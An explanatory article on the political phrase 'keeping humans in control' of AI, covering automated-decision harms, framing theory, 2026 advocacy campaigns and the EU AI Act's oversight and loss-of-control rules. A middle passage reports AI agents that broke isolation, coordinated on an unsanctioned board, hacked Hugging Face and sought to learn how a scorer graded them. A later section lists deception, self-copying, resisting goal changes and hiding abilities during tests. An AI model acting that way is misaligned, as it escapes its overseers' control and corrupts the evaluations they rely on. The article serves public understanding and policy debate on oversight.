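# "Keeping humans in control" as a shared message about AI risk

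## What "keeping humans in control" covers

Campaigners, trade unions, churches and lawmakers use the phrase "keeping humans in control" to describe what they want from artificial intelligence (AI) policy, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Some mean that a person should be able to understand and overturn a decision that software has produced about someone. Others mean that humanity should keep the power to decide its own future as AI systems grow more capable than people.

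In an everyday case, a woman applies for a loan or a disability benefit, a program scores her application, and she gets a letter refusing it. When she calls, the official can see the score but cannot explain it and has no authority to change it. Real cases have been similar. The notes to Overlap Podcast's *Digital Qualified Immunity* (2026) describe how Arkansas cut hours of home care for disabled and elderly people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes, when it replaced nurses' judgment with a formula. A judge blocked the formula in 2018 because the state had told nobody that the rules had changed, not because of the arithmetic. In Michigan, an automated system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and the state's own review found an error rate of 93%.

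Governments have since moved on from those old systems to newer ones. Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, is trying out AI in prior authorization, where an insurer must approve a treatment before agreeing to pay for it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued the government in March 2026 for information about the scheme. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) uses the records to argue for tighter legal limits on automated decisions by government. In Australia, *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that algorithms now assess the needs of people in aged care and in the national disability scheme, with nobody accountable for the result. These are all examples of everyday loss of control, in which a person cannot understand, contest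 or overrule an automated decision that affects them or that they are meant to supervise.

Civilizational disempowerment, which has not yet happened, would mean that humanity as a whole permanently loses the power to shape its future. For example, AI systems might run most companies, write and apply most regulations, and direct the police and the army. People would still vote and give orders, but this would not change what the systems do, and nobody would be able to switch them off.

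Humans could lose control suddenly, perhaps within days or months, if one or more highly capable AI systems pursued goals their developers never intended and outmanoeuvred or overpowered the people trying to stop them.

Humans could also lose control gradually. Companies, governments and cultural institutions would hand one task after another to AI because it did each of them better or more cheaply, until those institutions no longer needed people and had little reason to serve them.

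"Humans must stay in control" describes the remedy in both cases. The woman with the refusal letter needs an official who can overrule the score. The people in the imagined future needed to have kept a way to stop or redirect the systems they were building. But the measures required in each case have little in common. An appeals office with trained staff would do almost nothing to prevent an AI takeover, and a worldwide ban on the most advanced systems would not have restored any of the lost hours of home care in Arkansas.

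### A decision, a system, a future

The phrase "keeping humans in control" is ambiguous, partly because it leaves out what humans would control. People who use it may mean control over a single decision, an AI system, or society's future.

A person can control a single decision only if they have the authority to change it, enough information to judge it, and time to do both. The official on the telephone lacked at least two of these. Most complaints about automated lending, hiring and welfare concern this kind of control. Many laws address it, including Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use.

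Control over an AI system means that whoever builds or runs it can direct what it does, notice when it does something else, and stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who write about "AI loss of control" usually have this kind of control in mind. Its literature survey found many definitions that refer to AI escaping human oversight or operating outside human constraint.

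Campaigns and message tests now use an incident from July 2026 as the standard illustration. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was running through a set of hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking the platform.

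In the break-in, a company lost control of its systems for some days. This fits neither of the cases above, because no claimant was waiting for an official to reverse a refusal and humanity did not lose its future. The break-in could be a small example of how a catastrophe would begin, or a serious but more ordinary security failure. Deciding between the two requires an argument about how losing control of a system leads to losing control of the world. Chin and colleagues complain that writers on the subject often assume this step without explaining how it would happen.

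If anyone controls society's future, it is people collectively, and they have that control when they can decide what they want and bring it about. Chin and colleagues, who define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, think this is what people ultimately care about, and that authority over machines matters mostly as a means to it. As an example, they say that people need a dependable supply of food, whether or not they can command every system involved in providing it.

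People can keep one kind of control while losing another. An agency may let its staff reverse individual refusals but leave a bad formula in place for everyone who does not appeal. It may also fully control its software and use it to turn down people who deserve help. In gradual disempowerment, each AI system might do exactly what its owner tells it to while people lose control of the systems' combined effect.

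It also matters who has control. Chin and colleagues point out that one group can control a situation in which another has lost control. The Arkansas formula fits that description fairly well, since the state decided how to ration care and the patients could do nothing about it.

### Frames and how movements widen them

Sociologists who study social movements would call a phrase like "keeping humans in control" a frame, which is a way of presenting an issue that identifies what the problem is, who is responsible and what should be done. The idea comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1974 described the mental schemes people use to make sense of events. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews how researchers later applied the idea to protest. It describes activists as building frames deliberately, arguing over them, and using them to win supporters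 and put opponents on the defensive.

Benford and Snow divide the work into three tasks. Activists name a problem and assign blame for it, propose a solution, and give people a reason to act. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the next. In the American movement for nuclear disarmament in the 1980s, peace groups agreed that nuclear war was the threat but fought bitterly over its cause. Some blamed the arms industry, others capitalism, runaway technology, moral decline or one of the superpowers. Benford and Snow also note that how a group describes a problem tends to limit which solutions it finds reasonable, which is one reason a dispute about wording can be a dispute about policy.

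A master frame is a frame broad enough for several movements with different grievances to use. Snow and Benford set out the concept in a 1992 chapter. Civil rights language is the familiar example. The American civil rights movement presented segregation as the denial of equal rights that the law owed to every citizen. The core of that argument applies to more than race, so women's organisations, disabled people and gay and lesbian campaigners could use it for their own grievances. Benford and Snow count only a handful of master frames, among them rights, injustice, choice and environmental justice.

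They also cite a study of Chile by the sociologist Noonan that bears on breadth. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Chilean left framed politics around the working class, and feminists found no place in it. The call for a "return to democracy" under the dictatorship of the 1980s was looser, so women's groups could oppose the regime as feminists alongside its other opponents.

Frame extension means widening a movement's message to include the concerns of people it wants to recruit. For example, a peace group might start talking about local unemployment to attract trade unionists to its campaign against military spending. The term comes from Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986), who drew on fieldwork with two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements to explain what they called frame alignment in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*.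 Snow and Benford (2000) restate frame alignment as the process of bringing a person's interests, values and beliefs into line with a movement organisation's activities and goals. Extension is one of four types of frame alignment. Activists can also link two existing frames (bridging), emphasise a belief that people already hold (amplification), or try to replace an old understanding with a new one (transformation).

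Benford and Snow cite studies in which extending a movement's message set off internal quarrels over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. They also cite research on American labour in the late nineteenth century, when ordinary members stretched the movement's message in ways its leaders disliked. Leaders who widen a message to attract people cannot count on controlling how those people use it.

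"Keep humans in control" can serve as a master frame or as a frame extension. If a union worried about scheduling software and an organisation worried about human extinction each adopt the phrase for their own reasons, it is a master frame. If the organisation starts talking about scheduling software to recruit the union's members, that is frame extension, and the recruits may or may not come to share the organisation's original aim.

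### The phrase from 2017 to 2023

The ambiguity dates back at least to the first well-known lists of AI principles. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought researchers together at Asilomar in California, and the meeting produced its *Asilomar AI Principles*, a list of 23. Under number 16, headed "Human Control", people "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". This principle is in the "Ethics and Values" group, next to privacy and shared prosperity. Catastrophic and existential risks are at number 21, in a separate group of "Longer-term Issues", followed by a call for strict "safety and control measures" on AI systems that improve or copy themselves. The word "control" therefore appears in both groups, but the principle named after it is about delegating decisions.

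The institute explained that principle with everyday examples. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) began with map software and self-driving cars. Most people will let a program choose the route, but would they let the car choose the destination? This question is about single decisions. It leads to the larger possibility that a society might let machines choose its direction, but a reader could accept the principle without considering that.

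Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, saw a use for loose wording in another Asilomar principle, the one on "beneficial intelligence". He told Gizmodo, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." He wanted to get developers thinking about the consequences of their tools at all. His remark shows that the tactic was familiar in the same circle, but it isn't evidence that anyone drafted the human control principle to be vague.

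A similar phrase appeared in Europe the same year. *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an opinion adopted on 31 May by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), called for a "human-in-command" approach. The EESC is an advisory body in which employers, workers and other interest groups comment on EU policy. The opinion's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller of the Workers' Group, wanted people to "retain control over these machines at all times", as the EESC press release quotes her. She explicitly meant more than technical control. People should also decide if, when and how to use AI in daily life, including which jobs, kinds of care and medical decisions to give to it. The phrase already covered a wide range of issues, as the opinion addressed 11 areas of concern, from work and education to warfare and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.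 By January 2025, the EESC (2025) was describing existing EU legislation on AI as following the "human in command principle", in a text about AI at work.

In 2023 a different group, the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, named the worst outcome directly in its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. According to its introduction, the statement was short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted experts and public figures to see how many others shared that concern. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

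People who call for human control name a remedy without specifying the danger. The extinction statement does the opposite. It names a danger clearly distinct from harms such as a refused benefit claim, but it proposes no remedy, which helps explain how the chief executives of rival AI companies could sign it along with some of their critics. Both wordings attract broad coalitions because supporters can decide for themselves what the unspecified part should be.

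Campaigners have since tried to address present harms and emerging threats together. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group, issued a joint letter on both. In 2025 the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support. Later coalitions, such as the one behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration, have taken up human control as a shared message.

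The ban is a catastrophic demand, meaning a policy aimed at preventing civilizational disempowerment or extinction, and it makes the dispute over the phrase concrete. Someone who joins the cause because software cut a parent's home care might later support such a ban. Or a legislature might give that person a right of appeal, announce that humans are in control, and stop there. Benford and Snow quote a hypothesis that the sociologists Gerhards and Rucht drew from two West German protest campaigns of the late 1980s: the more problems a frame covers, the more groups it can reach and the more people it can mobilise. Gerhards and Rucht added the condition that people must find the connection between the problems plausible. It is an open question whether the phrase meets that condition, and whether its breadth helps or hurts the effort to prevent a catastrophe.

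## The campaigns that call for human control

Several campaigns made human control their message in 2026. A new American grassroots organisation chose the phrase as its name, and a group of popular YouTube creators used it as their slogan. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles, has the most varied supporters of these campaigns. Its signatories include the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, union officials, evangelical leaders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

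### The New Orleans meeting

The Future of Life Institute, which had produced the Asilomar principles in 2017, brought these people together. It tried out the idea at a meeting in Manhattan and then invited about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in January 2026. None of them knew who else was coming until they arrived, according to Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, a report for The Verge. The group included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials, progressives who had once pressed Bernie Sanders to run for president, and pro-Trump commentators. They talked under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants share what was said but not who said it.

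The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen this was deliberate, because she had seen corporate interests dominate other events on AI and society. The earlier Asilomar principles had drawn support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who all ran leading AI companies then or later. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's co-founder, said the new text was not an attempt to redo those principles. In his view, former colleagues were now racing to build more powerful systems, and the US government was backing them when it could have restrained them.

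Accounts of who wrote the Declaration differ slightly in emphasis. NBC News's *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* reports that a coalition of organisations drafted it at several gatherings, while the Future of Life Institute convened them and ran the process. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, worked on the text but could not attend the meeting in New Orleans. The draft that participants discussed there from 26 to 28 January, the institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has a preamble that the institute wrote itself. That preamble and the principles on human control appeared unchanged in the version published in March.

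Even the least popular item had the approval of 94% of the people at the meeting. The institute had picked the attendees, so the figure shows that very different critics of the AI industry could agree on a text, but not much about anyone else. However, a poll that the institute published with the Declaration also found wide support. Joe Allen, a former technology editor of Bannon's *War Room* show, told Nguyen he was surprised how fast everyone agreed on certain points. His examples, none of which was about superintelligence, were that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and that AI should not have legal personhood.

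### What the Declaration asks for

In the preamble, the signatories object to a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and later in most jobs and positions of authority. They think this race endangers national security, civil liberties, privacy, democratic government, childhood, family and faith. They want AI tools that people can trust and control instead. Neither the preamble nor the principles mention extinction.

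"Replacement" connects worries that usually belong to different groups. At the launch, Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said that a few companies openly want to build superintelligence, which by definition "can replace every human job" (Dawn, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026). A union member can hear this as a warning about employment, and an AI safety researcher can hear it as a warning about systems that nobody could stop.

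The institute counts 33 principles in five parts in its press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Dawn counted 34, perhaps because the draft listed one principle twice. The first part, "Keeping Humans in Charge", has seven principles, ranging from ordinary delegation to the most drastic demand in the document.

"Human Control Is Non-Negotiable" begins with a broad claim, "Humanity must remain in control." The next sentence repeats the Asilomar principle on delegating decisions to AI almost word for word. A hospital faces this choice about delegation when it decides whether software should rank patients by urgency, and a government would face it if it considered putting an AI system in command of its army.

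Under "Meaningful Human Control", people should have the "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override" AI systems. The word "capacity" matters because a benefits official with the legal power to reverse a decision may lack the time or information to use it. The wording would also apply to engineers supervising an experimental model at an AI company.

The "No Superintelligence Race" principle addresses catastrophic risk. It repeats the ban from the institute's 2025 statement, with the same two conditions for lifting it: scientific consensus and public support. It does not specify who would declare that scientists had reached a consensus, how anyone would measure public support, or which governments would enforce the ban.

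Three more principles deal with how companies design powerful systems and who checks them. "Off-Switch" would require that human operators be able to shut such systems down promptly. "No Reckless Architectures" would rule out designs that let a system copy itself, improve itself without people, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. This is stricter than the Asilomar group's position in 2017, which asked only for strict safety measures on systems that copy or improve themselves. "Independent Oversight" covers highly autonomous systems that people might not be able to control. An outside body, rather than the industry itself, would review them before development began and could forbid the project.

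The last of the seven principles, "Capability Honesty", would require companies to describe accurately what their systems can and cannot do. The others depend on it. For example, a regulator cannot decide whether a system needs an outside review if the developer misreports how autonomous it is.

Most of the seven principles concern an AI system and the people who build or run it. Someone refused a loan would benefit mainly from the principle on overriding.

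The clearest description of civilizational disempowerment is outside the seven, in the part called "Avoiding Concentration of Power". There, "Avoid Societal Lock-In" would forbid AI development that severely narrows humanity's options or permanently limits its say over its own future. The neighbouring principles oppose AI monopolies and government bailouts, call for sharing the economic benefits widely, and require democratic support before AI transforms work or civic life.

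The remaining parts of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* deal more with daily life. "Protecting the Human Experience" covers children, family bonds and addiction. Before release, chatbots would have to pass tests for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, as drugs do. "Human Agency and Liberty" covers privacy, free speech and religious practice, and opposes legal personhood for AI. The part on company accountability includes criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited products aimed at children.

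A legislature could turn some of these into a bill with little further thought, such as the rule that companies must label AI-generated content that people might mistake for human work. But "Shared Prosperity" is a goal that a tax, a public investment fund or a change in labour law might each serve, and the signatories would probably not agree on which to use.

### Who signed, and what they agreed to

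More than 40 organisations backed the Declaration when it launched on 4 March 2026. By December, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* listed 908 people and 313 organisations. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The individual signatories include Bannon and his fellow broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the businessman Richard Branson, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

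Nguyen had never seen a broader range of names on a political document. The signers span the political left and right, and Allen told NBC News that they ran from "reasonable techno-optimists" to "a few of us quasi-Luddites". However, the institute kept AI companies out of the drafting, which narrowed the range.

Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could have pressed lawmakers about child safety by itself, but that they would have more reason to listen if other unions, religious organisations and some political opponents joined in. Alan Minsky, who heads the Progressive Democrats of America, foresaw no political opposition from either side. That was optimistic, because according to Dawn, prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House already dismissed the institute's work as doom-mongering that would slow innovation and help China.

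The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is separate from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, added a supplement to its endorsement, supporting the "spirit" of the principles and setting out its own priorities. The draft required every signatory only to "agree with the spirit" of what followed. A labour organisation could therefore join because it wanted workers to have a say over the software that manages them, without committing itself to the exact terms of a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute at first listed the AFL-CIO itself as a signatory, and The Verge had to publish a correction.

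The public has mostly encountered the Declaration through Ekō, an international campaigning organisation that wants to deliver a million signatures to lawmakers and company executives. Ekō's petition, *The Human Statement*, showed 340,000 signatures in September 2026. Its signers support AI that people can understand, guide and override, and accountability to those it affects. In November another petition page, *Pro Human Declaration*, was still asking for help to reach a million. It opens with an attack on Musk and Altman and asks signers to support the headings of the Declaration's five parts. Both pages link to the full text, which contains the demand about superintelligence, but neither directly asks signers to endorse it. The 340,000 signatures are therefore good evidence that many people like the general idea, but weaker evidence that they support the superintelligence ban.

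Other versions use "control" in different senses. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) uses it to mean being able to stop a machine, comparing AI with nuclear plants, which have shutdown procedures, and aircraft, which have manual overrides. But it also asks that people "remain in control of the decisions that shape our lives". The Change.org petition *Sign If You Agree* promotes the Declaration and begins with control over personal data. In Malaysia, a consumer group reused the preamble in *AI Should Serve Humanity, NOT Replace or Endanger It* and added that AI should belong to everybody because its makers trained it on the sum of human knowledge.

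In February the Future of Life Institute also began promoting the message through an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human", with a budget of up to $8 million, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. US law bars it, as a charity, from campaigning for candidates, and Nguyen thought it was unclear how the coalition's agreement would carry over into elections. Aguirre also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. It plans to coordinate work on legislation, help countries other than the United States and China to cooperate, and develop messages that move people "from concern to action".

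### Humans in Control

Humans in Control is an American organisation that wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, became executive director in August.

The group's three "ground rules" are that AI should help people instead of replacing them, that companies and governments should answer for the harm they cause, and that nobody should build AI that humans cannot control. The first two apply to problems people already have. The third leads to the organisation's long-term aim, an international agreement that no country or company may develop superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that humans can control it. Each government would have to be able to verify that the others were complying. Unlike the Declaration, the group does not make public support a condition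 for lifting the ban.

Humans in Control explained its strategy on LessWrong, an online forum where concern about AI catastrophe is common. It believes the main obstacle to safeguards is a lack of political will, and that presidential primaries are a good time to build it because candidates are still working out their positions. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit their own teams. In states that vote early, volunteers can go to campaign events and ask candidates what they would do about AI. The nearer-term goal is for whoever wins the presidency to take executive action early in 2029. One legal arm pays for education and training, and a second pays for the work with candidates that a charity is not allowed to fund.

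Volunteers hear about jobs, data centres, child safety, scams and surveillance alongside catastrophic risks. This is deliberate frame extension, which means widening a movement's message to include other concerns of potential supporters. Humans in Control calls itself a movement "to protect families and future generations from unchecked AI" on a donations page for the general public, and shielding children from harmful content comes early in its list of aims.

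The organisation openly acknowledges that people who care about present harms may not want to organise around larger-scale loss of control, and that volunteers might campaign for policies that do nothing about the risks it was founded to reduce. It addresses these problems by offering training that links present harms to loss of control, making agreements with volunteers, and being open about its main goal. When it published the announcement, it thought it was too early to tell whether recruits would stay and build teams that could run without staff.

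Humans in Control is still small. Its ideal budget for its student programme was $75,000, enough for perhaps ten campus chapters, most of which would start with about $2,000. It planned a national day of action, "AI Reality Check", for 14 November, when volunteers would give local talks on AI risk. Later that month Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, wrote that grassroots groups get far too little money compared with the rest of the AI safety field, and that the time left to slow AI down is probably short. A founder of such a group has an obvious interest in saying so, but the gap between $75,000 for a student programme and $8 million for advertising in five states gives the complaint some support.

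### Team Human

Team Human started in autumn 2026, led by YouTube creators who have more than 300 million subscribers between them. They include Mark Rober, with 83 million, and the animated science channel Kurzgesagt, with nearly 26 million. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* invites the creators' viewers to sign a two-sentence statement, which claims that AI is developing faster than people's ability to control it and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

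The campaign lists a wide range of harms but makes a single demand, to "slow down AI." The list includes fake content, scams, deepfakes, election interference, artists competing with copies of themselves, and children growing up under algorithms that no parent chose. It ends with surveillance states, AI-designed pandemics, killer robots and human extinction. The creators' reasons for signing vary about as widely.

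Team Human also explains how a slowdown might work. Companies train the most advanced AI on specialised chips, so governments could track and guard those chips as they do the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and use their control of the chips to restrict when and how anyone builds new systems. The United States, China and other major countries would have to slow down together, because any company or country that did so alone would fall behind. An international watchdog, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, would check that they complied. The campaign cites three precedents: the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the agreement that protected the ozone layer and the eradication of smallpox.

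Elsewhere on the page, the organisers join the call for no smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe and the public agrees to go ahead. This is a stronger demand than the one in the statement. People who sign the statement ask for a slowdown, which could mean a delay of months, a limit on computing power or a halt lasting decades. Team Human reports that the heads of the four leading AI companies have also publicly called for a slowdown. If so, supporters of a slowdown might disagree sharply about how much to slow down.

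The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement, promised to deliver the names of the campaign's signers to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn. The campaign also asks signers for a postal code so that it can send each signature to the signer's representative.

### ControlAI

ControlAI doesn't use the broad message, despite its name. Its *Superintelligent AI* opens with experts' warnings that AI poses an extinction risk comparable to nuclear war, then proposes a ban on developing superintelligence without first mentioning jobs, deepfakes or chatbots.

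The argument is that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, nobody knows how to contain or control it, and building it anywhere could kill everyone, so governments must stop anyone from building it. ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. Defining it by power instead of cognitive ability makes loss of control part of the word's meaning, because it is hard to see who would overrule a system more powerful than every nation.

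ControlAI tries to persuade legislators one at a time. Since November 2024 it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, as well as the British prime minister's office. It also works with journalists and online creators, and helps people write to their representatives. By August 2026 it counted more than 125 British and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters of its campaign, including Viscount Camrose, a former British minister for AI.

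These numbers are some evidence that mainstream politicians will listen to a campaign that talks about extinction. It is harder to say how many of them would vote for a ban. A December 2025 Guardian report, which ControlAI links to, described British parliamentarians as joining a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems, and a government could regulate those systems without banning any of them.

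ControlAI has also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, as has Pause AI, another group that campaigns against the race to build more powerful systems. Both groups name the worst outcome in their own campaigns and evidently see no conflict in endorsing a document that leaves it out.

### Slogans and demands compared

The breadth of a campaign's wording does not determine how specific its demand is.

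| Campaign | Wording | Harms named | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | "Humanity must remain in control" | Replacement of people in work and relationships, concentrated power, harm to children, loss of privacy and liberty | 33 principles of varying precision, including a conditional ban on superintelligence |
| Ekō's petition for the Declaration | AI under "meaningful human control" | AI companies deciding everyone's future on their own | People stay in charge, and AI is accountable to those it affects |
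| Humans in Control | The organisation's name, and "We should not build AI we cannot control" | Job loss, data centres, child safety, scams, surveillance, catastrophe | A verifiable international agreement against superintelligence that nobody has shown to be controllable |
| Team Human | "Keep humans in control of AI" | Fake content, scams, harm to artists and children, surveillance, pandemics, extinction | A global slowdown through international agreements |
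| ControlAI | An extinction risk "on par with nuclear war" | Extinction | A ban on developing superintelligence |

Ekō and Team Human use very similar slogans but make very different requests. A right to appeal automated decisions, or stricter liability for AI companies, would partly meet Ekō's request but not Team Human's, because neither measure would slow AI development much.

The Declaration contains both kinds of request. A lawmaker could adopt a good part of it by passing its principles on child safety, labelling and liability. Many signatories would probably welcome those laws, but they would not advance the principle on superintelligence.

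Even the campaigns with specific demands differ in what they ask for. Under a slowdown, companies might still build superintelligence, but later. The Declaration's conditional ban would last until scientists and the public were satisfied, which could take five years or never happen. ControlAI asks for a prohibition and gives no condition for lifting it.

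## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, wrote one kind of human control into law. Many of its duties concern high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is used in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring, credit, education or law enforcement, or if it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a lift. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems, which means people must be able to monitor, overrule and stop them while they are in use.

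The Act also covers the possibility that people lose control of the most advanced AI models, but in different articles that apply to different companies. A politician who says that Europe has put humans in control could mean either set of rules.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Under the first paragraph of Article 14, providers (the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market) must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This requirement covers the interface, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. A screen that showed a doctor only the word "discharge", with no reasons and no way to disagree, would probably fail it.

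Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Oversight matters most where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on the quality of training data.

Under paragraph 3, the provider can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place, or do both. For example, it might add a pause button and instruct the deployer to have a second person check a sample of the results. More autonomous systems and riskier uses require stronger measures.

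Paragraph 4 lists five things that overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
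- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The provider has to make these things possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves companies and regulators much room to disagree about what is required. The paragraph also gives overseers abilities without specifying how often to use them, so a recruiter could have the power to reverse any rejection but never use it.

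Paragraph 5 is stricter, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. However, if lawmakers consider this check disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

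Article 26 also requires police who use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect to get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. This does not apply when they are making a first identification based on objective facts linked to the offence. Police also may not make a decision that harms someone legally based solely on the system's output.

### An employer with a CV-screening tool

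Suppose a retail chain buys a program that scores job applicants' CVs. The program would normally count as high-risk, because employment is one of the Act's sensitive areas. This would still be the case if a recruiter approved every score. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for.

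The chain is the deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out its duties. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the tool performs and normally keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool puts people's health, safety or rights at risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool, and it must tell its own staff and their representatives before using it to rank staff for promotion.

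The recruiter who oversees the tool needs to know its weaknesses. For example, the provider may have trained it mostly on the CVs of people with unbroken careers, so it gives lower scores to applicants who spent a few years raising children. She should notice if scores for applicants from one town suddenly drop. She also needs to know whether a score of 62 means a 62% chance of doing well in the job, or only that the applicant ranked above most of the others.

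She must be free to interview someone the program ranked 2,900th. She should be able to set the program aside for applicants it handles badly, such as those with foreign qualifications, and to stop the whole process if the scores stop making sense.

Human oversight depends on the employer as much as on the software. If the chain gives the recruiter two hours to check 3,000 applications, she has 2.4 seconds for each. She would have every power in Article 14 but almost no chance to use them. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time for a decision or a minimum share of results to review, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regulator could still argue that she lacks the "necessary support".

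These two articles give the applicant notice, but the recruiter has the power to change the result. The EU's data protection law separately gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

### Losing control of a model

The Act's rules on catastrophic risk apply to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and is large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

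The Act gives companies that provide these models four duties, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that run them from attack.

Article 55 does not mention loss of control. The Act comes closest in a recital, one of the introductory passages that explain a law's purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention, along with models that copy themselves or train other models. The recital also covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination, disinformation and a chain reaction that could affect up to an entire city, field of activity or community, but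 it does not mention human extinction.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is more explicit. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code to help companies comply with the Act. It names four systemic risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
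- harmful manipulation.

Loss of control here means people lose the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code suggests this could happen if a model deceives people, seeks power, copies or improves itself, or resists attempts to change its goals.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, describes the procedure. The company works out how a model could escape control, tests whether it has the relevant capabilities and tendencies, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also has to guard against a model that hides its abilities during the tests. It then compares the results with risk levels it defined in advance, leaving a safety margin in case the tests are wrong or safeguards fail.

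For example, a developer might define one level as a model's ability to copy itself to an outside server without help. If a new model reached that level, the developer would need to show that its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If it could not, the developer would have to withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, and add safeguards and reassess it before going ahead.

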